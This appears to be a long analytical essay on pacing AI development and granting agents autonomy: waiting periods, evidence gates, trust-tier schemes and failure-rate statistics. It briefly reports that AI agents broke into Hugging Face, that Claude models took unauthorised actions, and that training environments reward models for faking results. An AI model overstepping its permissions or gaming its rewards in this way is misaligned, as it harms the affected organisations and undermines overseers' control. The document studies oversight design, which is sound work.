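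| Waiting period | Days to the first successor | Days from the fifth to the sixth | Days for all six | Most successors possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 4 | 236 | No limit |
| 14 days | 134 | 18 | 320 | 26 |
| 60 days | 180 | 64 | 596 | 6 |
| 90 days | 210 | 94 | 776 | 4 |

The 14-day wait adds only 12% to the first cycle but makes the sixth nearly five times as long. Its effect is small while people do most of the research and grows large once AI systems do it quickly, which is when Amodei fears the process could get out of control. He therefore has a reason to introduce the rule early, while it adds little delay.

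The comparison with a control rod is imperfect. Control rods absorb neutrons, so each round of a reactor's chain reaction leaves fewer neutrons for the next. A waiting period puts more time between rounds but doesn't limit how much more capable each new model is. If one round produced a dangerously capable model, a 14-day wait would delay its work on a successor, but the dangerous model would already exist.

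Gould and Bostock tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI might accelerate its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers kept working during the wait with the best model that had already completed its own, which was only slightly less capable than the new one. By comparison, Amodei had written in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

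Lifland used the same group's modelling and assumed, generously, that the law took effect in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait delayed them by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively. These are medians from wide distributions. They are similar to Gould and Bostock's figures, but both sets come from the same modelling work, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland supports the proposal but wants a longer period. His group has discussed allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.

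### Objections to the 14-day rule

Anthropic itself decides which work counts as improving capabilities and which counts as safety. Tech Trenches objects that the exemption depends on this distinction. It can be hard to draw in some of Anthropic's current work. Mynavi News reports that the company is reviewing its training data and its reinforcement learning environments, where a model learns by trial and error, to improve alignment. A new model could help by finding tasks that reward cheating. Fixing those tasks would make the next model more honest, but probably also better at the work, since it would no longer learn to fake results.

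Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge such cases. There would be fewer of them under annawang's version, because the company could use a new model only for safety testing during the wait. But the company then couldn't use a powerful new model for security work just when it had something more valuable to protect.

Outsiders also have no way to check the dates. As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic has not said that anyone will monitor the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish the records. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside every frontier company with roughly the access employees have, which would in principle solve this problem, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the laboratories have not fully kept this promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual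 property. An evaluator without access to the computing logs could not confirm that the company had kept to the wait. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and gives this as a reason for a law.

The most obvious complaint is that 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposes for the law. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calculates the rule's effect on assumptions that favour Anthropic. If AI passed beyond human control after six more generations of Claude, and no progress happened during the waits, the rule would delay that outcome by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate, which allows research to continue, is less than half that.

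Anthropic describes the rule as a small first step. The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time, and that Amodei thinks even a short wait is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Lifland calls the effect "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. A company that has never kept a model out of its own research will probably find problems with its definitions and access controls, and it would be better to find them during a 14-day trial than under a 90-day law.

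Häggström is not persuaded, because Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without assurance that his competitors will do the same. In Häggström's view, someone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay it. Amodei is reluctant because, by his account, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait could erase most of any lead Anthropic had. This is a strong argument for a law that binds every company, but a weaker one for choosing 14 days rather than 30.

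A law that binds only American companies could shrink their lead over Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It concludes that releasing finished models to the public later would probably preserve the American lead, since Chinese developers would have less to copy. Limiting the use of AI in AI research, as Amodei proposes, would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

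### The six-week delay and the August pauses

Another measure Amodei announced in the same essay combines a date with a condition. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by then. The 14-day rule has no such condition. If researchers found a serious fault on day 13, the rule would still let the model begin capabilities research on day 15, and Anthropic would need some other reason to stop it.

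Alongside the delay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News. It also began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not say how serious the issues were or how many remained.

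The delay does very little to slow AI. Lifland's modelling suggests that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, because other research continues, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial", but he is comparing it with the gap between competitors. A delay can use up much of a company's lead and still barely change when the industry reaches a given capability. A better argument for this delay is that Anthropic did security work during it.

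Outsiders cannot audit these dates either, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November plan. The one partial check is that Anthropic had already disclosed a pretraining delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that the company postponed something, but notes that Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough.

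After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause in August on reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. It announced the pause on 18 August and, according to *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. The pause gave staff a definite period to work on safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell from its length alone whether they finished.

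Anthropic also paused some of its training that summer, after Claude models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, while pretraining researchers worked on safeguards and security. Each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its previous work, so the length of its reassignment depended on how quickly it met them.

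### The case for ship dates

Only a ship date can force a release. Its supporters see this as an advantage because many people may have to prepare for the same event. If the coding agent is to merge code on its own from day 30, the security team knows when its automatic checks must be ready, the support team can arrange for someone to be on call, and the reviewer can agree to start other work. With only the evidence gate, teams would not know the date, so some would prepare too early and others might not start until the agent had passed.

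Predictability also helps people outside the company. Customers can plan their own tests and changes to their procedures around an announced date. If a coming model is good at finding security holes, other software companies know how long they have to fix their products. A company that misses an announced date usually has to explain why, but a delay may attract no attention if the release depends only on meeting a performance standard.

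Ship dates can also prevent endless postponement. No test reduces the risk to zero, so someone who prefers the current arrangement can always ask for more evidence, such as another 500 merges. Delay also causes harm, particularly if AI speeds up medical research as its developers hope, and a company should consider that harm along with the harm a system might do. In his September essay, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

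Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, expects that research alone could easily take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI risks. He therefore wants companies to adopt preliminary safety commitments early and revise them as problems appear, much as they do with their products. Under that approach, a deadline for a new monitoring system makes sense even if the first version will be crude.

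The argument is weaker for autonomy itself. People can improve a crude monitoring system after launch, but an agent given autonomy too soon may do irreversible damage. A ship date is therefore easiest to defend where mistakes are minor and reversible. The coding agent might meet that condition if it changed only an internal tool, but not if it handled customers' payments.

A company could also set a date for the decision and leave the outcome open. On day 30, the manager would have to grant or refuse the agent's new autonomy and give reasons either way. This would keep the decision from being put off without forcing the company to release an unfit agent. Other teams would still have to prepare without knowing the outcome, so the company would lose some of the coordination that a ship date provides.

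## The case for combining evidence with minimum periods

A company doesn't have to choose between an evidence gate and a waiting period, because it can require both. If E is again the day on which an agent first shows the required results, and W is the day on which its waiting period ends, the agent may receive its new autonomy on day T only if

T ≥ max(E, W).

An agent gains autonomy only once it has passed its tests and the minimum period has ended on day W. The period can therefore delay autonomy but never trigger it. A manager who instead promises autonomy after "500 clean merges or 30 days, whichever comes first" has agreed to grant it on day 30 even if the agent has not reached 500.

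Requiring both a number of merges and a minimum period covers the weakness of each condition alone. A coding agent that makes 400 merges a day could reach a 500-merge requirement in little more than a day, long before anyone noticed a fault that appears only when the company sends its monthly invoices. Another agent could complete a 30-day wait with only four merges.

### The Digital Apprentice

Feng and colleagues' five levels describe how much an agent may do, but not how it moves from one level to the next. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a rule for moving between levels. Their agent learns one professional's way of working and has a separate level, or tier, for each skill. It might send appointment reminders on its own but need approval before giving a client any advice.

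| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observer | Watch people work, without producing anything | Guides what it learns |
| L0, sandbox | Write drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft |
| L1, draft | Produce work intended for use | Approves each piece before it takes effect |
| L2, autonomous | Carry out the skill alone under monitoring | Steps in for exceptions |

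The agent starts by observing for N sessions, after which a person's authorisation is enough to move it to L0. The paper gives no value for N and sets no minimum number of days. Every later promotion must satisfy a formula:

promote if and only if C1 and C2 and (no scorer, or Q1) and H = 1.

Most of its terms depend on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct within a window of consecutive outputs.

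- C1 requires improvement. The correction rate in the current window must be lower than it was three windows earlier.
- C2 requires a low rate. The current correction rate must be no higher than a set limit.
- Q1 applies only if the company has a validated automatic scorer. A set proportion of the outputs in the window must reach an acceptable score.
- H records human authorisation. It equals 1 once a person has explicitly approved the promotion, so the agent cannot promote itself.

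Suppose each of the coding agent's windows contains 100 merges and the limit is 5%. If the reviewer corrects 12, 9, 6 and then 4 merges in four successive windows, the agent meets C1 and C2. Because C1 compares windows that don't overlap, no agent can earn a promotion before its fourth window ends. The formula therefore requires a minimum amount of exposure, here 400 merges, but no minimum time.

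Read literally, C1 also blocks an agent that is good from the start. If the reviewer never corrects anything, the correction rate stays at zero and can't fall, as C1 requires. A company using the formula would need to waive C1 for agents whose correction rate is already very low.

The system moves a skill down a tier without a human decision when the correction rate passes a separate limit, or when the agent becomes too uncertain about inputs unlike those it knows. To regain the tier, the agent must satisfy the formula again and get a new authorisation. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because an unnecessary demotion wastes some of a reviewer's time, while an unjustified promotion can do harm. However, the correction rate is a weaker warning at L2, where the person looks only at exceptions and will correct less even if the work gets worse.

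In a small pilot, Weber and Taneja gave 40 to 60 prompts in each condition to a Qwen model and had a second model, Gemma, grade the answers on six qualities. The average score was 0.717 when the first model could only retrieve source documents, and 0.957 after the researchers had turned those documents into guidance on the professional's method and style. It fell to 0.930 when they switched to unfamiliar topics, and returned to 0.957 when they changed how the system generated its answers. This shows that the system can detect and repair a drop in its own grades. The pilot did not test the promotion rule, so it provides no evidence that a low correction rate at one tier predicts safe work at the next.

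### Trust that fades with disuse

An agent under Weber and Taneja's rule keeps its tier through a long idle period. Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, would instead let trust fade when an agent is not working. The proposal is a single-author Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It dates from September 2026 and expires after six months.

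Sato gives each agent five scores between 0 and 1, all starting at 0.5. They measure whether its confidence matches its results, whether it asks for help at the right moments, whether it finishes what it starts, whether it avoids actions it later has to undo, and whether it adapts after a refusal. The scores come from a log that the agent cannot edit. The system recommends more authority only when:

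1. all five scores have reached the operator's thresholds;
2. each score draws on at least 20 sessions;
3. no score is declining; and
4. no strongly negative event, such as a policy violation that ended a session, has occurred in the last 30 days.

A person must then approve the increase, and the operator cannot turn off that requirement. The 20 sessions set a minimum exposure, and the 30-day waiting period starts from the agent's latest serious failure rather than its first day of operation.

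Without new evidence, the gap between a high score and 0.5 must shrink by at least half over each score's half-life, which is 30, 45 or 60 days by default. A simple curve that does this is

score after t idle days = 0.5 + (starting score − 0.5) × 2^(−t/half-life).

With a half-life of 45 days, a score of 0.88 for asking for help falls to 0.69 after 45 idle days. This decay makes sense mainly because the agent's tasks and the policies it works under may have changed in that time. The agent doesn't lose skill from disuse as a person might, because an unused model's weights don't change.

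The draft opens by comparing agents with employees, who lose trust "if months pass without any demonstration". Under its rules, inactivity lowers an agent's scores but does not automatically reduce its authority. In Sato's example, an agent's overall score drops from 0.87 to 0.71 during a 45-day gap and its authority stays the same. If a score falls below a further threshold, the system recommends a reduction in authority. Operators may automate the least urgent reductions, but a person must approve the more urgent ones. An agent that has just committed a serious violation could therefore keep its level until someone approves the reduction, whereas Weber and Taneja would demote a failing agent at once.

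The draft also contradicts itself about agents with poor records. One clause forbids any score from rising without new evidence, while another lets a score below 0.5 drift back up towards 0.5. Under the second clause, an agent that had performed badly would look more trustworthy after a few months of doing nothing, though not enough to be promoted if the thresholds were above 0.5.

### Fifty actions or fourteen weeks

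*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a faster system. Every new agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, however well it did in tests. The system scores its last 50 actions out of 100, with accuracy counting for 25%, efficiency for 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each. To move up, the agent must keep its score more than five points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole window. The five-point margin stops agents near the boundary from repeatedly moving up and down. Safety has its own minimum, and an agent that falls below it loses its tier immediately, whatever its overall score.

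The pattern sets no minimum time. An agent that takes 400 actions a day around the clock completes 50 in three hours. If it makes a serious mistake in 1% of its actions, it has a 60% chance of making none in those 50. AWS does recheck an agent after each change to its prompt, configuration or tools, and a single unauthorised tool call in the adversarial tests blocks the new version.

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sets minimum times but no minimum exposure. An agent spends at least two weeks as an Intern, which can only read and report, at least four as a Junior, which needs approval for every action, and at least eight as a Senior, which acts and then notifies people. It therefore needs at least 14 weeks to become a Principal, which acts alone within its domain.

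Besides the minimum number of weeks, a Junior needs an accuracy above 95% to become a Senior, and a Senior needs more than 99% to become a Principal. Each promotion also requires security checks, evidence of business value, no critical incidents and sign-off from named roles. But the accuracy requirement doesn't specify a number of tasks, so a Junior that made one recommendation a week for four weeks and had all four accepted would meet both the time and accuracy requirements.

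| Scheme | Minimum exposure | Minimum time | Human approval of promotion | Demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | N sessions of observation, then four windows of outputs | None | Required | Automatic |
| Sato | 20 sessions | 30 days since the last serious failure | Required | Usually needs approval |
| AWS | 50 actions | None | None described | Immediate |
| Cloud Security Alliance | None | 2, 4 and 8 weeks at successive levels | Required | Automatic for a Principal after a significant incident |

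All four are proposals, and only the Cloud Security Alliance describes an organisation using one. An unnamed healthcare IT team kept an agent at the Intern level for two weeks, then measured its work as a Junior for four. People approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. The account ends before the agent acted without approval, so it doesn't test the levels where the framework matters most. Josh Woodruff, who wrote the framework, also runs a company that offers help implementing it. In June 2026 the alliance released *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane*, which builds the framework into a wider governance scheme, and labelled it as open for peer review.

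### Bake time in software releases

Software companies already combine evidence with minimum periods when they release new versions. In a *staged rollout*, engineers send a small share of traffic, perhaps 1%, to the new version while the old one handles the rest. They compare the two versions' errors, speed and crashes. If the new version does well for a set *bake time* at each stage, they raise its share to perhaps 10%, then 50%, then 100%. If it does badly, they send the traffic back to the old version.

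Engineers set the bake time according to how long faults take to appear. More traffic exposes rare faults sooner. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and a fault affects one request in 100,000. If the new version receives 1% of the traffic, the fault appears about once every ten days. At 10%, it appears about once a day.

Other faults take time to appear, no matter how much traffic there is. A program that slowly uses up memory may run for six days before it crashes. An error in a weekly report can't appear until the report runs, and then someone has to notice it. The bake time must be long enough for the slowest fault the engineers want to catch before going further to show up. They can't wait for every possible fault, so they also keep a way to return to the old version.

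A coding agent adds a further delay because its mistakes are in the code it writes. The reviewer may find nothing wrong with a merge that later corrupts the month-end accounts. The company can get more merges by giving the agent more work, but it still has to wait until the end of the month to see their effect on the accounts.

### Reassessment intervals in Anthropic's policy

A company can also use a calendar to decide when to retest a system. It then makes sense to act on whichever trigger comes first, because reaching the date leads to a test rather than a grant of autonomy, and an early test is at worst unnecessary.

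Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used two triggers of this kind. It required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive it. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective training compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic said it measured the second trigger in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of those improvements.

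The interval was once three months. According to Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to the policy, one round of evaluations finished three days late because teams were improving their methods. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Although a deadline helps ensure that testing gets done, it can also reduce the quality of the tests.

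Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes a new commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps that interval. It also requires a separate analysis when Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

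The policy therefore still has both a calendar trigger and a capability trigger, but a fourfold increase in compute no longer appears in its timing rules. Anthropic itself judges whether a model is significantly more capable. The 30 days are a deadline for publishing an analysis rather than a waiting period, and the company can use the model during that time.

### A combined rule for the coding agent

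The company with the coding agent could use a rule with four parts. Before the agent may merge alone:

1. at least 14 days must have passed since it began work;
2. it must have completed at least 1,500 reviewed merges, none of them harmful;
3. a named person must have approved the change; and
4. the days and the merges must all belong to the current version.

The company has to define "harmful" in advance, for example as a change that exposes customers' data or interrupts the service. It should also count harmful changes that the reviewer stopped. Otherwise the record would show how well the agent and reviewer work together, not how the agent would do without her. One harmful change would return the count to zero.

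Which condition delays the agent depends on how much work it does.

| Merges a day | Days needed for 1,500 merges | Earliest day for approval | Condition that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75 | 75 | Merges |
| 40 | 38 | 38 | Merges |
| 100 | 15 | 15 | Merges |
| 400 | 4 | 14 | Days |

The 14-day waiting period has an effect only if the agent makes more than about 107 merges a day, because at lower rates it takes at least 14 days to reach 1,500 merges. At higher rates, the waiting period prevents the agent from qualifying on merges whose faults have had no time to appear. At 400 merges a day, for example, the first 1,500 will have been in use for at least ten days when the waiting period ends.

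At 40 merges a day, the protection is incomplete, because by the end of day 38 only the 960 merges from the first 24 days have been in use for 14 days. A stricter rule would require all 1,500 merges to have been in use for 14 days. The agent could then qualify on day 52 at 40 merges a day, or day 18 at 400.

The named approver may refuse even when the agent has met both minimums. She might know that the team is about to start handling payments, which the agent's record does not cover. Naming an approver also makes it harder for the team to treat day 38 as the day the agent automatically gains its autonomy.

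### Delay, arbitrary numbers and tired reviewers

The combined rule is slower, taking at least 38 days at a rate that could meet the earlier 500-merge requirement on day 13. Because it restarts with each model version, some agents may never qualify. If the supplier replaces the model every 30 days, an agent making 40 merges a day reaches only 1,200 before starting again. At 400 merges a day, it would qualify on day 14 and work alone for 16 days before the reviewer had to return.

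The delay is less of a burden than these figures suggest because the agent keeps working throughout, with the reviewer's approval. If the supplier allows it, the company can also keep using the version it has already tested while a new one builds its record under review, though it goes without the new version's improvements for a while. For minor updates, it could use a shorter requalification, similar to the faster review in Feng and colleagues' certificates.

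The company could also reduce the delay by adopting Weber and Taneja's separate levels for each skill, and letting the agent merge documentation corrections on its own before it touches anything important. This saves time only if the safer kinds of work require fewer merges. If the company divided 40 merges a day equally among five kinds of change and required 1,500 of each, every kind would take 188 days.

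The numbers can also seem arbitrary, since there is no obvious reason to prefer 14 days to 12, or 1,500 merges to 1,400. The Cloud Security Alliance does not explain why its periods are two, four and eight weeks, and AWS offers its thresholds only as a starting template.

A company can derive both numbers from its own circumstances, though. It can choose the number of merges from the rate of harm it will accept, since 1,500 clean merges support a rate below about 0.2%. It can choose the number of days from how long people took to discover past harmful changes. If they found 95% within 14 days, the company has a reason to wait 14 days and knows it will miss roughly 5%. It still has to decide how much harm is acceptable, but any other schedule involves the same decision, even if nobody states it.

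The objection about reviewers is more serious because it concerns the evidence itself. If a careful review takes ten minutes, reviewing 40 merges a day takes six hours and 40 minutes, every day for 38 days. At 400 merges a day, the company would need at least nine people reviewing for eight hours a day. Reviewers with that workload may start approving changes without reading them, and the agent's record will then improve even though its work has not.

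This problem affects the proposed schemes to different degrees. The Cloud Security Alliance names approval fatigue as a risk at the Junior level, yet requires a high acceptance rate to leave that level. Sato lowers an agent's judgement score when a reviewer approves its request in under 30 seconds, treating the quick approval as a sign that the request was trivial, but the reviewer may not have read it.

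Weber and Taneja recommend monitoring the reviewer with *seeded checks*, in which the company plants known errors among the real work and counts how many she finds. With the coding agent, the company would need to block any planted changes she approved from reaching customers. If she caught only half the errors, 1,500 apparently clean merges would provide about as much assurance as 750 checked by a perfect reviewer. To get the assurance of 1,500 perfectly checked merges, the company would need 3,000, which would take 75 days at 40 a day and tire her further. It would do better to share the work among more reviewers or let automatic checks handle the routine parts.

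The minimum period also gives customers, engineers and monitoring systems time to find faults the reviewer missed. If a harmful change gets past her on day 2, they have until at least day 14 to find it before the agent can merge alone. Without the minimum period, an agent making 400 merges a day could qualify on day 4.

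## What elapsed time measures

Elapsed time is evidence of reliability only if the system did relevant work during that time and someone would have noticed a failure. A coding agent that goes thirty days without a harmful merge had 1,200 chances to cause harm if it made 1,200 merges. If it sat idle, it had none, and the company knows no more about it than on the first day.

### The rule of three

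Suppose each merge has the same chance, p, of being harmful, and the merges are independent, so one harmful merge makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that n merges in a row are all clean is

(1 − p)^n.

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run of this length would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

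When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,500 clean merges, the bound is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. The combined rule for the coding agent is based on this figure.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of keeping a clean record. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on how likely the agent was to be reliable before the record began, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

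| Merges a day | Merges in 30 days | Upper bound after 30 clean days | Clean days needed to support a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 2.5% | 7,500 |
| 40 | 1,200 | 0.25% | 750 |
| 400 | 12,000 | 0.025% | 75 |

All three agents have gone 30 days without a harmful merge, yet the bounds on their harmful-merge rates differ by a factor of 100. An agent needs about 30,000 clean merges to support a rate of 1 in 10,000, which would take more than two years at 40 merges a day.

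The number of days does support one claim on its own. If an agent makes n merges in 30 clean days and continues at the same pace, the bound allows for 3/n × n = 3 harmful merges in an average month, whatever n is. A company that cares about harm per month rather than harm per merge therefore learns the same amount from a clean month with any of the three agents. But this holds only while the workload stays the same, and an agent that no longer waits for a reviewer will probably get more work. If it makes ten times as many merges, the same record allows for 30 harmful ones a month.

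A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. With one harmful merge in 1,200, the bound rises from 0.25% to 0.4%, and the agent needs about 700 more clean merges to bring it back to 0.25%.

### The chance of seeing a fault during a wait

Someone who designs a waiting period has the reverse problem, which is to estimate how likely a fault is to appear before the wait ends. Suppose a fault occurs at a steady average rate of λ times a day. Divide a wait of T days into m short intervals. The chance that the fault stays hidden in any one interval is about 1 − λT/m, so the chance that it stays hidden throughout is (1 − λT/m)^m. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−λT). The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

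1 − exp(−λT).

The table applies the formula to Anthropic's 14-day wait and to the two ends of the range that Amodei proposed for a law.

| Average frequency of the fault | Seen within 14 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 86% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Once in 30 days | 37% | 86% | 95% |
| Once a year | 4% | 15% | 22% |

A 14-day wait would probably miss a fault that occurs once a month, and even a 90-day wait would miss a yearly one more than three times in four.

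These figures assume that the system is in representative use and that someone notices the fault. If evaluators gave the system only a tenth of its normal workload, a fault that usually occurs once in 30 days would occur about once in 300. The chance of seeing it would fall to 5% for a 14-day wait, 18% for 60 days and 26% for 90. With ten times the normal workload, the chance of seeing it within 14 days would be 99%. A company can therefore shorten a wait by running more copies of the system, unless the fault depends on the date, like an error in monthly invoices.

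Amodei's proposal bars a new model from helping to improve later ones during the wait. If a fault appears only in that kind of work, the wait would not reveal it, however long it lasted. Safety research is still allowed and may resemble the barred work closely enough to reveal some of the same faults.

### Why very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate

Some systems need failure rates so low that nobody could run them long enough to demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the requirement that critical equipment on civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate, called a *prior*, and updates it as evidence arrives. If a system has run for time t₀ without failing, the chance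 that it will run for a further time t without failing is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

The numbers a and b describe the prior, roughly as if the observer had already seen a failures in b hours. Littlewood and Strigini reduce the formula to t₀/(t₀ + t) for an observer who begins with almost no knowledge. After any clean period, that observer should expect only a 50:50 chance of another one equally long.

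For the coding agent, 30 clean days would give a 97% chance of one more clean day, a 50% chance of another 30 and an 8% chance of a clean year. For the aircraft, an observer would have to see a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of a billion more, which would take a single system about 114,000 years.

A strong prior shortens the wait, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior rather than the test. In another of their examples, an observer wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours but will test it for only a thousand. That observer must essentially believe before the test begins that the system will run for a million hours.

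Fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system whose developers tried to repair each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so the ones that remain are rarer and harder to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. An agent that improves quickly in its first month may therefore improve much more slowly in its second. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident that it hasn't except to run the repaired system for a long time.

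In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier work and found its basic message still valid, though they denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could demonstrate. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. But as tests grew longer, the main doubt became whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct. The same doubts apply to a coding agent that makes 30,000 simulated merges overnight.

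### Miles for automated cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the statistics of clean records to automated cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, automated cars would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that they do no worse. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to show more than that. They converted the miles into years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

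| Type of failure, with human drivers' rate per 100 million miles | Miles to show a rate no higher than theirs, if no failure occurs | Miles to measure the true rate to within 20% | Miles to show a rate 20% better than theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09) | 275 million (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 11 billion (500 years) |
| Reported injuries (77) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
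| Reported crashes (190) | 1.6 million (1 month) | 51 million (2.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The figures in the last column assume an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The same fleet could take a month to show that it crashes no more often than people do, and more than a decade to show the same about deaths. Anyone who sets a single trial period has to decide which kind of failure the trial is meant to rule out. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before cars went on sale, and recommended adding other methods, including simulation and pilot studies.

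In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) calls the 400 years "just silly". He points out that 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His objection to the years is sound, but it doesn't change the number of miles.

Software suppliers can have far larger fleets. If 1,000 companies each used the same agent for 40 merges a day, the supplier would have records of 30,000 merges in less than a day. One company could rely on that pooled record only if its code and procedures were similar to those of the others. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

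Airlines put new aircraft into service long before anyone can demonstrate their safety over a whole working life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that this is justified because regulators need enough confidence for only the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, the experience supports another six months with a larger fleet, and so on. The company with the coding agent could proceed the same way, starting with unreviewed merges in one small part of its software. The first stage still needs good evidence from design and testing, and the first passengers or customers bear the risk if that evidence is wrong.

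### How far prior evidence reduces the burden

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only a car's record on the road. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, add evidence from before the road test, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor supplies one or two beliefs they can defend, rather than a complete prior, and the method uses the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

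In their main example, the assessor begins with confidence θ that the car has reached an engineering goal of ε deaths a mile, where ε is a hundredth of the human rate. The required rate, p, is the human rate itself. The least favourable prior puts all the remaining doubt just above p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. To reach 95% confidence, the number of clean miles must be at least

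n = [ln 19 − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (p − ε).

The 19 comes from the 19-to-1 odds that correspond to 95%. The table also includes a similar calculation for the coding agent, with a required rate of 1 harmful merge in 10,000 and a goal of 1 in a million.

| Confidence beforehand that the system has reached the goal | Clean miles for the car | Clean merges for the agent | Days at 40 merges a day |
|---|---|---|---|
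| 90% | 69 million | About 7,500 | About 190 |
| 10% | 476 million | About 52,000 | About 1,300 |
| Not used (rule of three) | 275 million | About 30,000 | 750 |

Strong prior evidence cuts the amount of failure-free operation required by three quarters, but with weak prior evidence the assessor needs more than the rule of three requires. In this example, the Bayesian calculation and the rule of three roughly agree when the assessor starts out 50% confident that the agent meets the stricter goal. The Bayesian calculation therefore doesn't reduce the requirement for a company whose agent has no better than even odds of meeting that goal.

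The 90% has to come from evidence other than driving on the road. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods even if they can't verify the machine-learning software that drives the car. For the coding agent, the equivalent might be an independent check that blocks any change to customer data, or a tested way to undo every merge within minutes, but a reviewer's good impression of the agent would not be enough.

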